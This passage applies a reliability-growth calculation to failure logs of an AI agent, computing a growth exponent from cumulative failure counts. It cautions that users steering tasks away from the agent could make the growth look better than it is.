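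Suppose such a log contained 50 failures in the first 10,000 task-hours and 20 in the next 10,000. The cumulative totals of 50 and 70 give β = ln(70/50)/ln 2 = 0.49, which would indicate strong reliability growth in a hardware test. But users might have learned which tasks not to give the agent. To tell, an engineer would need to know which tasks the agent was given and which version was running in each period.
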